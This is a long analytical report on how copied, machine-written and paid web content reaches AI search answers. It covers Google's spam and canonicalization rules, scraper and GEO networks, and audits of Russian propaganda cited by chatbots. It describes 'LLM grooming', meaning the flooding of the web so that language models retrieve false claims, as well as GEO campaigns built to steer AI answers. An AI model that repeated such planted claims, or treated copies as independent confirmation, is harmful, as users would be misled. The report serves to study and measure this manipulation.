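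The researchers divided all the sites into 20 groups by PageRank score, and again by TrustRank score, and inspected a sample from each group. Spam made up almost 20% of the second-highest PageRank group and half of the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, but TrustRank was much less useful further down. Keeping only its top ten groups raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86% and discarded 45% of the good sites. One of the researchers alone judged which sites were spam.

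More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank could not distinguish the good ones from the bad. A high score also does not show that a site's material is original, or that the site still belongs to the organisation that earned the links.

### Which copy the search engine shows

Search engines handle duplicates separately from spam. According to Google's *What is canonicalization*, Google identifies each page's main content, groups pages where that content is the same or very similar, and chooses one canonical page to represent each group in search results. Google crawls that page most regularly and the duplicates less often. The duplicates can be on different domains. According to Google's *Canonical*, a help page for site owners, only the canonical address in a set can enter the index.

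Google describes the canonical page as the most complete and useful one for searchers, which need not be the one that appeared first. The signals it lists include redirects, encryption and the site's own list of its pages. A site owner can also add a canonical tag, a line of code that names the preferred address, but Google treats it as a hint. Search Engine Journal's *How Google Chooses Canonical Page* summarises an interview in which Illyes said that Google weighs at least twenty signals and uses machine learning to set the weights.

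The choice can go wrong in several ways, according to Google's *Fix canonicalization issues*:

- In rare cases, Google picks a copycat site that has taken the content without permission.
- A hacker can insert a canonical tag or a redirect into a legitimate page, which may lead Google to show the hacker's address instead.
- A faulty server can return one site's content at another site's address.

A scraper can also change the canonical tag to point to its own copy. TechRadar's *A massive industry you've never heard of is destroying your favorite websites* describes a site called News Nation USA that did this with TechRadar's articles and replaced the authors' names with others. A scraper that copies a page's code unchanged also copies the original tag, which still points to the real source. TechRadar found that copied articles sometimes ranked above the originals and even appeared in Google's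 "Top stories" box. The article dates from around 2022, and TechRadar was one of the victims, so it shows that such errors happened but not how common they were. News Nation USA also sold guest articles for $275, each with two links to help the buyer's search ranking.

Google advises syndication partners to keep licensed reprints out of search engines. It does not recommend canonical tags for these articles, because the partner's page is often very different from the original. If the sister paper in the ferry story ignores this advice, its shortened version may not join the *Harbour Post*'s cluster, in which case a searcher will see both.

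Google may also miss corrections or pick them up late. If it has chosen the scraper's page to represent the ferry story, it will crawl the *Harbour Post*'s page less often and may be slow to notice that the figure has changed from 4,000 to 1,400. Even after a page changes, Google may keep it in a cluster for up to two weeks. A small correction might not separate the two pages, since Google splits them faster when the difference is large and clear.

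### Google's rules since 2024

Before Google tightened its rules, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year to measure how well optimised pages did (*Is Google Getting Worse?*, 2024). Only a small share of the web's product reviews used affiliate links, which earn the site a commission on sales, but most of the search results did. Pages that relied more on such links tended to have simpler text. Google's ranking changes sometimes reduced the spam, but the effect was mostly short-lived.

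The study ended before Google's new policies, so it is now a historical baseline. Its results also do not apply to searches in general, because reviews are among the most profitable pages to optimise. Nor does a commission make a review false. Still, the comparison with the wider web suggests that ranking can concentrate commercial pages as well as filter them out, which matters for an agent that relies on search.

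Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three new spam policies. These policies and Google's older rule on scraping cover most of the ways people profit from copied text.

**Scaled content abuse** means producing many pages of little value to readers, mainly to manipulate search rankings. Google's examples include machine-translated pages, pages stitched together from other sites, and groups of sites set up to hide how much one owner publishes.

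**Expired domain abuse** means buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its standing with search engines, for instance by selling medical products on a former charity's site. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described this old practice.

**Site reputation abuse** means placing another party's content on a well-ranked site mainly to benefit from that site's standing. For example, an educational site might carry payday loan reviews that their author also distributes to other sites. This works because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. Google's reviewers consider identical copies on several other sites to be one sign of abuse. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns owners that moving such content to another established site may violate the policy there too.

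Google can penalise pages that break its reputation rule. For users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it may instead rank the part of the site containing them separately, without a penalty, so the same search can return different results in Dublin and London.

The current policies also prohibit fraud, including fake customer support sites and false contact details for a business. The invented ferry refund line would break that rule. If a site receives many valid copyright complaints, all its pages may rank lower, which gives publishers a reason to report scrapers.

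Google also employs people to grade search results. It uses their grades to test its ranking systems and does not apply them to individual pages. Since January 2025, its guidelines have assigned the lowest grade to pages whose main content is almost entirely copied, paraphrased or machine-generated, with little effort or added value. This applies even if the page credits its source. That is reasonable for search, where the goal is to send people to the original, but the credit is useful to an agent because it shows that the page is a copy.

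### Does enforcement work?

Google reported in April 2024 that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had forecast. It did not publish the measurements behind the figure, so outsiders cannot check it. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only what appeared in search results, and the pages may still be online.

Google runs automated spam filters all the time and occasionally releases improvements to them, called spam updates. The dates of these updates come from Google's status dashboard and, for the last two, from the trade press.

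| Spam update | Start | Time to roll out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 26 days 15 hours |
| March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 19 hours 30 minutes |
| June 2026 | 24 June 2026 | 2 days 1 hour |
| August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 2 days 16 hours |
| September 2026 | September 2026 | 13 days 16 hours |
| December 2026 | Early December 2026 | Under way on 8 December |

Google released one spam update in 2025 and five in 2026, which may mean better enforcement or more spam to fight. The September update took nearly 14 days (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*). Google expected the latest update, in December, to take up to a week, although it gave two weeks on LinkedIn (Schwartz, 2026, *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*). The length of a rollout doesn't show how many pages lost rank.

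New spam is cheap to make. In March 2026, Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reported on AutoBait, a network that the advertising security firm DoubleVerify had discovered and named. A single group ran more than 200 sites, filled them with slideshows written by a language model, and covered them in advertisements. The operators had left their prompts in the sites' code. In one, they told the model to open with "the most sensational or shocking points", and in others they asked for photographs that looked like casual smartphone pictures.

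Each article page cost less than $2.25 to generate. If advertisers paid $5 per thousand views, a page would recover that cost after 450 views and could make a profit long before Google caught it. Many of the sites used expired domains that had once hosted legitimate content, including the former site of a financial blogger who had died. An agent that judges a page by its domain's age or past reputation would trust these sites too much. DoubleVerify sells tools for detecting such sites, so it has an interest in publicising them, but the exposed prompts are unusually direct evidence of how the operators worked.

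AutoBait's articles were generated rather than copied, so a search for near-duplicates might miss them. Many read as nonsense, though, and a filter for writing quality may catch those.

### What protection an agent gets

An agent that searches through Google with Google's permission automatically benefits from much of this work. Pages that Google has removed will not appear in the results. Google will also have reduced most sets of near-identical copies to one result, so the agent is less likely to count them as separate sources.

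However, this protection is suited to people, who rarely look past the top results. For that reason, Gyöngyi and colleagues concentrated on highly ranked sites and did not consider it critical to sort the 13 million sites without incoming links. An AI agent can easily open thirty results. It may also write long, specific queries that few legitimate pages match, so a page that Google has only demoted can still appear near the top.

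Combining results from several search engines weakens the protection against duplicates, because each engine chooses its own canonical page. If Google shows the *Harbour Post* and another engine shows the scraper, the agent receives the same article twice and could mistake the copy for independent confirmation. Reworded copies may get past even a single engine, because Google groups pages as duplicates only when their main content is very similar.

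Many agents don't use Google. Its policies forbid automated queries, including scraping its results, without express permission. Developers without that permission can use a search API, which returns results as data for a program to read. Brave, for example, sells access to its own index. Google's penalties and updates don't apply there, so the agent gets only the filtering that the provider has built. An API that supplies stored text may also keep returning the old version of a page after its owner has corrected it. A demotion in search doesn't necessarily affect AI tools either. In one case, they kept reading a site of invented statistics after it had lost its search rankings.

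An agent loses the search engine's protection when it follows a link on a page. In the ferry example, a good search result can lead the agent to the passengers' forum, where a link leads to the fraud page even if Google ranks that page low. Cloaking adds a further risk, because a site that can recognise an agent can send it text that neither Google's crawler nor a human visitor receives.

Even the best search engine does not give an agent its data on copying. Google may have grouped forty addresses as copies of the ferry story, but an ordinary search result does not show the agent how many copies there are, which one Google found first, or why it chose the one displayed.

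## Audits of what AI search tools cite

Outsiders can audit an AI search tool by asking it questions and examining the links in its answers, even though they can't see how it chooses its sources. These audits have found copied articles, machine-written pages and paid promotion among the cited sources.

### Tracing a quotation to its publisher

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), describes a test of eight AI search tools that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in February 2025. The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, using only excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results. They gave each excerpt to every tool, asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, and graded the 1,600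 responses by hand.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of them and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Grok 3 linked to error pages in 154 of its 200 responses.

Some of the links went to copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet its paid version, Perplexity Pro, cited syndicated copies for three of the Tribune's ten articles. The free version cited an unofficial copy of one. ChatGPT cited a syndicated copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News, even though USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler. A link to a syndicated copy deprives the publisher of a visit but probably misleads few readers. An unofficial copy is riskier because its owner has no agreement with the publisher to leave the text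 unchanged.

The Tow Center did not publish a total for copies, so these cases don't show how common the problem was. The task was also more likely to turn up copies than an ordinary question would be, since any full copy of an article contains the excerpt. The researchers ran each query only once, although the tools' answers vary from run to run.

The tools have changed a great deal since then and later audits have set different tasks, so the results can't be compared directly. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly, but scores dropped by 16–17% on average when the chatbots weren't given options to choose from. In over 70% of the errors, the chatbot had retrieved the wrong page or failed to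 find a relevant one. When a chatbot had the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% correct compared with 89–91% for the other languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details. The BBC is unusually easy to find on the web, so the chatbots would probably do worse on a newspaper like the invented *Harbour Post*.

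Proper credit remained rare in early 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, with web search on, by asking about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. Of the responses, 52% linked to a Canadian news site but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text, so users who don't open the links will seldom learn who did the reporting.

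### How many cited pages a machine wrote

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment that real users had typed into AI search tools. The answers cited 26,266 different web addresses, and a program extracted text from 19,154 of them. Most of the study's figures depend on Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, which classified 3,056 of those pages, or 16%, as machine-written.

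The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The paper does not seem to use the same denominator for every tool, but the tools rank in the same order when the denominator is all the addresses each one cited.

A detector can wrongly flag human writing or miss machine writing. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked for false alarms with 200 texts that people had published before 2022, and Pangram flagged none. A sample of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, but even a rate that high would account for only slightly more than one of the 16 percentage points. They checked for misses with 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news, and Pangram missed 33 (31%).

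If Pangram missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because nobody confirmed that a machine had written all 105 articles, and pages about health or climate may be easier or harder to classify than news. The 16% is probably an underestimate if "machine-written" includes articles that a person drafted and a model polished. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no disclosure of AI use on any of the 200 flagged pages they examined, so they could not compare the detector's results with what the publishers said.

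Machine-written text can be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on US government sites, including a large archive of research papers, where a scientist may have used a language model to improve the English of a sound article. The detector also doesn't check for copying. It would probably not flag the scraper's version of the ferry story, even with its errors. It might well flag a version reworded by a language model, but it would be just as likely to flag an original article by the same model. An auditor has to compare pages with each other to measure copying.

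The audit shows why a blocklist of bad sites would help little. Outside the 25 most-cited domains, 59% of domains appeared only once, and two-thirds of the 1,754 domains with a flagged page had only one flagged page. An agent that encounters a site only once has no record of its past reliability.

### One network of paid articles and its copies

Some companies sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI search tools will retrieve and repeat it. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one Chinese network that publishes GEO articles for paying clients. They started from the producers, whereas most audits start from an AI tool's answer and work back to its sources, a method that can't identify who produced them.

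They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. Then they collected the names of other clients from those accounts' articles, searched for these names to find more accounts, and repeated the process. They accepted an account into the network if it showed at least one sign of coordination:

- it promoted several clients;
- it shared near-identical titles about a client with another account;
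- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts doing so.

The researchers used this process to find 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They analysed the article histories of 1,985 of them and counted 466,357 paid placements. They excluded a separate group of accounts that mostly advertised fake customer service numbers, a fraud similar to the invented ferry refund line.

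These accounts have very few followers. The median on Bilibili, the platform with the most complete data, is nine. The articles are increasingly rankings, such as the ten best anti-wrinkle creams, that match the wording of a shopper's question.

The size of the network is an estimate, since only the two ordered articles were certain to be paid for. In a check of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 65, of which 60 belonged to the network, a precision of 92%. Accepting all 72 would have given a precision of 90%, because 65 of them belonged to the network. The sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. The count of placements is also uncertain, because only 11% have a known client's name in the title. Software classified the rest, and a human annotator agreed with its labels for 89% of 153 articles.

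In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI search tools nine shopping questions that the network's articles targeted, usually three times each. The researchers could retrieve 1,580 different pages cited in the answers, and they report the network's share of these pages at three levels.

| Level | A page counts if | All nine tools | Wenxin (Baidu) | 360 AI Search | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
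| Strict | A network account published it | 4.5% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Extended | It meets the strict test, its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Broad | It meets the extended test, or it mentions the client anywhere | 20% | 38% | 15% | 16% |

The strict level can only detect pages on the three platforms the researchers searched, while the extended level also detects copies on other sites. The extended level adds about 43 pages overall, with the largest increase for 360 AI Search. Baidu's Wenxin found many of the articles on Baidu's own publishing platform, but most of the other tools found the network's articles mainly as copies on portals and aggregators. An agent that ignored the three platforms would still have read many of the same articles on other sites.

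The extended level misses copies with new headlines and includes some genuine news articles and accidental byline matches. Removing these false matches lowers the strict share to 3.9% and the extended share to 5.8%. The broad level counts every page that mentions a client, including honest reviews, so 20% is an upper limit. ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could link to the network by author, byline or title, so its 16% could consist entirely of independent coverage.

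The promotion of one bicycle brand shows how a network can make sources appear to agree. Its promoters described the market as "one king and four queens", with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers. One of those two answers cited both a network article and a page on PCauto, a site outside the three platforms. The two pages share a passage of 2,630 characters, so they are not independent sources. Tang and colleagues could not establish which page copied the other. Google's AI Overviews handled the same claim better, attributing the brand's title to commercial promotion.

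### Why the naming rates do not prove an effect

Tang and colleagues also tested whether answers mention the network's clients. They chose 14 clients with long campaigns, asked one shopping question for each, and compared how often the client and a leading brand in the same category appeared. Across 334 answers from eight tools, the clients appeared in 52% and the leading brands in 68%.

These figures don't measure the effect of the paid articles, because nobody knows how often the tools would have named the clients without them. The campaigns added 52 percentage points if the tools would otherwise never have mentioned the clients, but only two if honest reviews alone would have put them in 50% of the answers. The leading brands can't serve as a comparison, because they are different companies with different reputations.

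The difference between 52% and 68% is uncertain because the 334 answers came from only 14 questions, and results varied widely by question. The client appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories and in at most 17% in four others. Once the researchers allowed for this variation, the data were compatible with anything from a 37-point deficit for the clients to a 7-point lead.

Clients with more placements did not appear more often, which counts against the idea that volume alone increases visibility, although 14 clients is a small sample. But in the nine-question test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The cited pages may have caused this difference, but a brand that many people already discuss will tend to appear in both search results and answers, whether or not anyone pays for articles.

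The results may not apply to other tools and markets. All the queries came from the United States, and the researchers queried ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs that ran older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

### Why a tool reads the copy

An AI search tool may cite a copy because it cannot open the original. A publisher can put articles behind a paywall, or list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore that file, but if a tool respects it and a syndication partner or scraper site has no such restriction, the tool can read only the copy. This would explain why ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News copy of USA Today's article.

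*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's services on 11,500 queries. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters and the BBC, that use robots.txt to tell Google not to use their pages in Gemini's answers. Google's AI Overviews are still allowed to use those pages, but they also cited sites with this block less often than ordinary Google results did. Grossman and colleagues did not check whether the pages cited in their place were copies.

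A free page covering the same story as a paywalled article may be independent reporting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that AI models readily covered paywalled Canadian stories, mostly because competing outlets had published free versions. Readers can't tell from a list of links whether the tool found a competitor's own report or a copy.

AI companies can also get text from third-party scrapers. Waugh (2025), in *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies*, describes firms that openly sell scraped pages, including some that boast of getting past paywalls. Human, a security company, set up decoy websites to attract AI companies' crawlers. The crawlers never visited, yet the AI tools could still describe the sites. Human's logs showed visits with the signatures of well-known scraping services, so the company concluded that AI developers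 probably outsource the scraping. Human, which sells protection against such bots, called these results preliminary.

A larger experiment identified the suppliers more precisely. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting program a different text:

1. Each site described an invented person or company and had ten blanks, for details such as a home town or a favourite food.
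2. When a program visited, the server filled the blanks with words reserved for that visitor. It recognised visitors by the name their software gave and the network they came from. Google's crawler might read that Alice was from New York, and OpenAI's that Alice was from Los Angeles.
3. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies.
4. If a chatbot said that Alice was from New York, and at least one more detail matched what Google's crawler had seen, the researchers concluded that the chatbot's information had come through Google.

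The method worked for 18 of the 22 chatbots. The researchers counted ten that returned text the sites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some of these connections were already public, such as Claude's use of Brave, but others were not, including Perplexity's and Qwen's use of text from Google's crawler. Six returned text that the sites had shown to visitors posing as ordinary web browsers. Those visitors could have been the AI companies' own crawlers or hired scrapers.

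Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and, on the other ten, added a robots.txt file asking all crawlers to stay away. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned text from both groups of sites. Only Duck.ai stopped returning text from both. The chatbots were evidently using stored copies, so asking crawlers to stay away after the sites had been copied was largely useless.

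An audit of links would miss errors that come from stored text. A tool with an old copy of the ferry story could give the figure as 4,000 while linking to the corrected page.

The experiment did not test whether chatbots use scraper sites, because all of the text came from the researchers' own pages. It also made stored copies easy to detect, because no other pages described the people and companies the researchers had invented, and their prompts urged the chatbots to report anything they could find. A site that blocks crawlers from its first day might be better protected, since no search engine would have an earlier copy to supply.

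### Whether the cited page changed the answer

The links in an answer are an incomplete record of what the tool read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), an audit of about 14,000 real conversations, found that Perplexity visited around a dozen relevant websites per answer but cited only a few. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its responses. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands come to appear in AI answers, also warns against treating the links as a full record of what a tool retrieved. A scraper's page could therefore shape an answer without appearing among its sources.

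An AI search tool can also link to a page that made no difference to its answer, since the model may have learned the fact in training or found it on other pages. Audits that count links to Russian propaganda sites therefore can't show from the count alone whether those sites changed the answers.

When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy on the BBC questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The retrieved pages as a group therefore changed the answers, but this doesn't identify which page was responsible. Grossman and colleagues made small edits to queries, such as adding a question mark, and found that answers were more alike when their source lists were more alike (correlations of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini). But a small edit could change the answer directly as well as changing the list of sources.

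To isolate the effect of one page, researchers have to add or change it themselves and compare the answers. For example, if an assistant gives a passenger the wrong ferry refund number and links to a scraper site, an auditor can record the link but would have to remove the page and ask again to learn whether the number came from it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed their own content on platforms that AI search tools often cite. The content appeared in both the text of the answers and the links.

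## Republished Russian state media and the dispute over AI answers

Russian state propaganda is the best-documented case of copied text reaching AI answers, because researchers often know who published the original and which claims are false. They still disagree about how common the problem is. Since 2025, auditors have put the share of answers that repeat or cite such material at 4% to 71%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions they asked and in which answers they counted.

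### RT articles on 400 other domains

RT, formerly Russia Today, is a news organisation funded by the Russian government. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union sanctioned RT's parent company, and service providers had to suspend the channel. For *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024) searched other sites for copies of RT's articles. They collected 1,547 English-language articles from 2023: 490 opinion pieces, 497 articles with "Zelensky" in the headline and 560 with "NATO". Opinion pieces suit this search because they have distinctive headlines and openings, and because RT prints their authors' names, so the same byline on another site is strong evidence of copying.

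The researchers used the Information Laundromat, a tool they had built themselves, which works in two stages:

1. The tool submits a headline, passage or web address to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo, to the news database GDELT, and to a plagiarism detector.
2. It compares the results with the original by gestalt string matching. This technique finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then repeats the search in the text on either side of that run. The similarity is twice the number of matched characters divided by the combined length of the two texts.

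For example, "overcharged by £12 each" and "overcharged by 12% each" have 23 characters each and share 22 of them, so their similarity is 0.96 despite the wrong figure.

Schafer and colleagues found identical or nearly identical articles on about 400 domains. When they tested EU search results from Belgium, copies appeared on 316 domains. The sites included full mirrors of RT, fake local newspapers, news aggregators and state-controlled outlets in countries such as Cambodia and Zimbabwe. One was a men's site about sport, grilling and cars that took nearly all its world news from RT.

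Some of these sites credited RT and others did not, so an agent that refuses to open RT's own site can still read its articles elsewhere, sometimes with nothing to identify the source. Schafer and colleagues could not determine why the owners copied RT. Some may share its politics, others may only want visitors, and RT may not know about all the copies. The figure of 400 is incomplete because the tool relies on search engine listings and would miss thoroughly reworded articles. The study measured what was available on the web and did not test AI tools.

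### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, republishes pro-Kremlin material on a much larger scale. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, puts the network at over 190 sites, while the American Sunlight Project (2025) counted 182 domains and subdomains.

The network produces little or no original material. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*, it spreads content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers through many sites that look independent. One state news story can therefore appear at dozens of web addresses, which is the "source magnification" that Carrasco Rodríguez described.

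NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 9,800 a day. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, puts the figure at about 6,000 a day in 2024 and as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the Pravda network's intended audience is probably machines, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Its reasons were the network's size, its heavy duplication and the poor quality of its pages for human visitors. This would make the network an example of LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with claims in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve them. But the conclusion is an inference from the sites' design, and it concerns only what the operators want. Finding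 out whether the network changes AI answers requires testing those answers.

### Audits of false claims

NewsGuard started the dispute in March 2025 with *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots* (Daly) describes how NewsGuard's analysts put 15 false claims to each chatbot in three styles (innocent, leading and malign), producing 450 responses. According to Riddle, a website about Russia, the chatbots debunked the claim in 48% of responses, gave no answer in 18%, and linked to a Pravda site in 56 responses.

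Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test on 22 April 2025 with a very different result. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and got 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked, and five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

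In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of how five AI models handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded this fake human rights group, which is under EU and US sanctions. Demos drew 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and tested the models in English, French and German. Miller (2026), who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the group's purpose. A further 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the reader about the source's status. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the remaining 52% or so rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

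The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids, in this case claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71% of its 128.

The largest of these tests found low rates. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 computer-generated questions, some drawn from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. Even on questions about the Kremlin's own narratives, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also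 cast doubt on it.

### Audits of cited sources

In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) counted sources instead of false statements. They collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated.

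Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reports that ISD asked four chatbots over 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages and found Russian sources in about one in five answers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, reported a much higher rate, 57%, from about 180 questions. But it counted "state-aligned" media from several countries, including Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, so its figure doesn't measure Russian influence.

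| Audit | Material tested | Size | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 450 answers | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts, mostly obscure | 416 answers | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| The same | The same | The same | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD, reported by Euronews, November 2025 | The war in Ukraine | Over 300 questions | Including a Russian source | About 20% |
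| FDD, March 2026 | Citations in AI answers | About 180 questions | Citing state-aligned media from any of several countries | 57% |
| Demos, reported by Miller, July 2026 | 50 claims from a sanctioned group | 3,000 answers | Endorsing or uncritically repeating a claim, or treating it as a legitimate side of a debate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 256 answers | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
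| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian election | 18,263 answers | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and Ukraine news | Nearly 90,000 answers | Agreeing with Kremlin propaganda | Under 10% |

Some of these groups have something to sell. NewsGuard markets FAILSafe, which supplies AI companies with debunked claims and can track the websites behind influence campaigns. The consultancy Policy Genome publishes its language comparisons next to an invitation to commission an audit. Greene and Shapiro are academics, but they call for more support for independent tools like theirs. Other companies sell generative engine optimisation, and Miller counts more than 50 of them. Miller doesn't accuse them of working for hostile states, but warns that a state could easily use the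 same methods.

The propagandists benefit from high figures too. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### The choice of questions

Greene and Shapiro think earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale, but the choice of questions matters more. A small sample makes a rate less certain, but it is as likely to make the rate too low as too high. Alyukov and colleagues got a rate of 5% from only 13 prompts.

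Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 60% of its answers on data voids and 2% of its other answers. If 5% of an auditor's questions concern data voids, the overall rate will be about 5%. If half of them do, the same chatbot's rate will be 31%. GDI deliberately asked only about data voids, so its 70% measures the worst case and doesn't indicate how often users encounter it.

The wording of prompts also affects the results. ISD found Kremlin-attributed sources in just over 10% of responses to neutral queries and almost a quarter of responses to malicious ones, which it had designed to elicit pro-Russian views. NewsGuard used a mix of prompt styles, which would raise its rate in the same way. According to Swiss reporters cited in flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in a prompt to count toward that rate. NewsGuard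 declined to release its full list of prompts. In a commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), the writer retried two of them, and ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both claims as false, but two prompts are only anecdotal evidence.

Leading questions are still worth testing, because people who have already heard a rumour tend to use its terms when they ask about it. An agent that has read one bad page may do the same when it searches for confirmation.

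### What counts as repeating a claim

NewsGuard and Alyukov's team disagree less than their headline figures suggest. They tested different sets of chatbots but found links to the Pravda network at similar rates: 56 of 450 answers (12%) in NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of 160 (9%) on the five prompts that Alyukov and colleagues borrowed from NewsGuard. They differ much more on how many answers they judged to have repeated a falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard conflated repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. Outsiders can't check how much difference this made without NewsGuard's coding scheme.

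GDI's results show how much can depend on the rule. One of its questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says this had not happened, but Russian state media had reported it. Mistral gave four kinds of answer when GDI asked the question eight times:

- it found no evidence for the claim;
- it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that such claims are sometimes exaggerated;
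- it attributed the claim to the ministry without a warning;
- it stated the capture as a fact.

GDI counted all but the first kind as repeating the claim. That included Claude's answer, although it was a good one. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and said that every report it had found came from two Russian state outlets, Sputnik and TASS, and that both were quoting the ministry. It also told the user that it had found no independent confirmation.

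The rates are much lower when counting only answers that present the claim as true. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated the claim, or about 20% of all 128 answers. For Mistral, the figures are 48% and 34%. These rates are still far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, as expected for questions about data voids.

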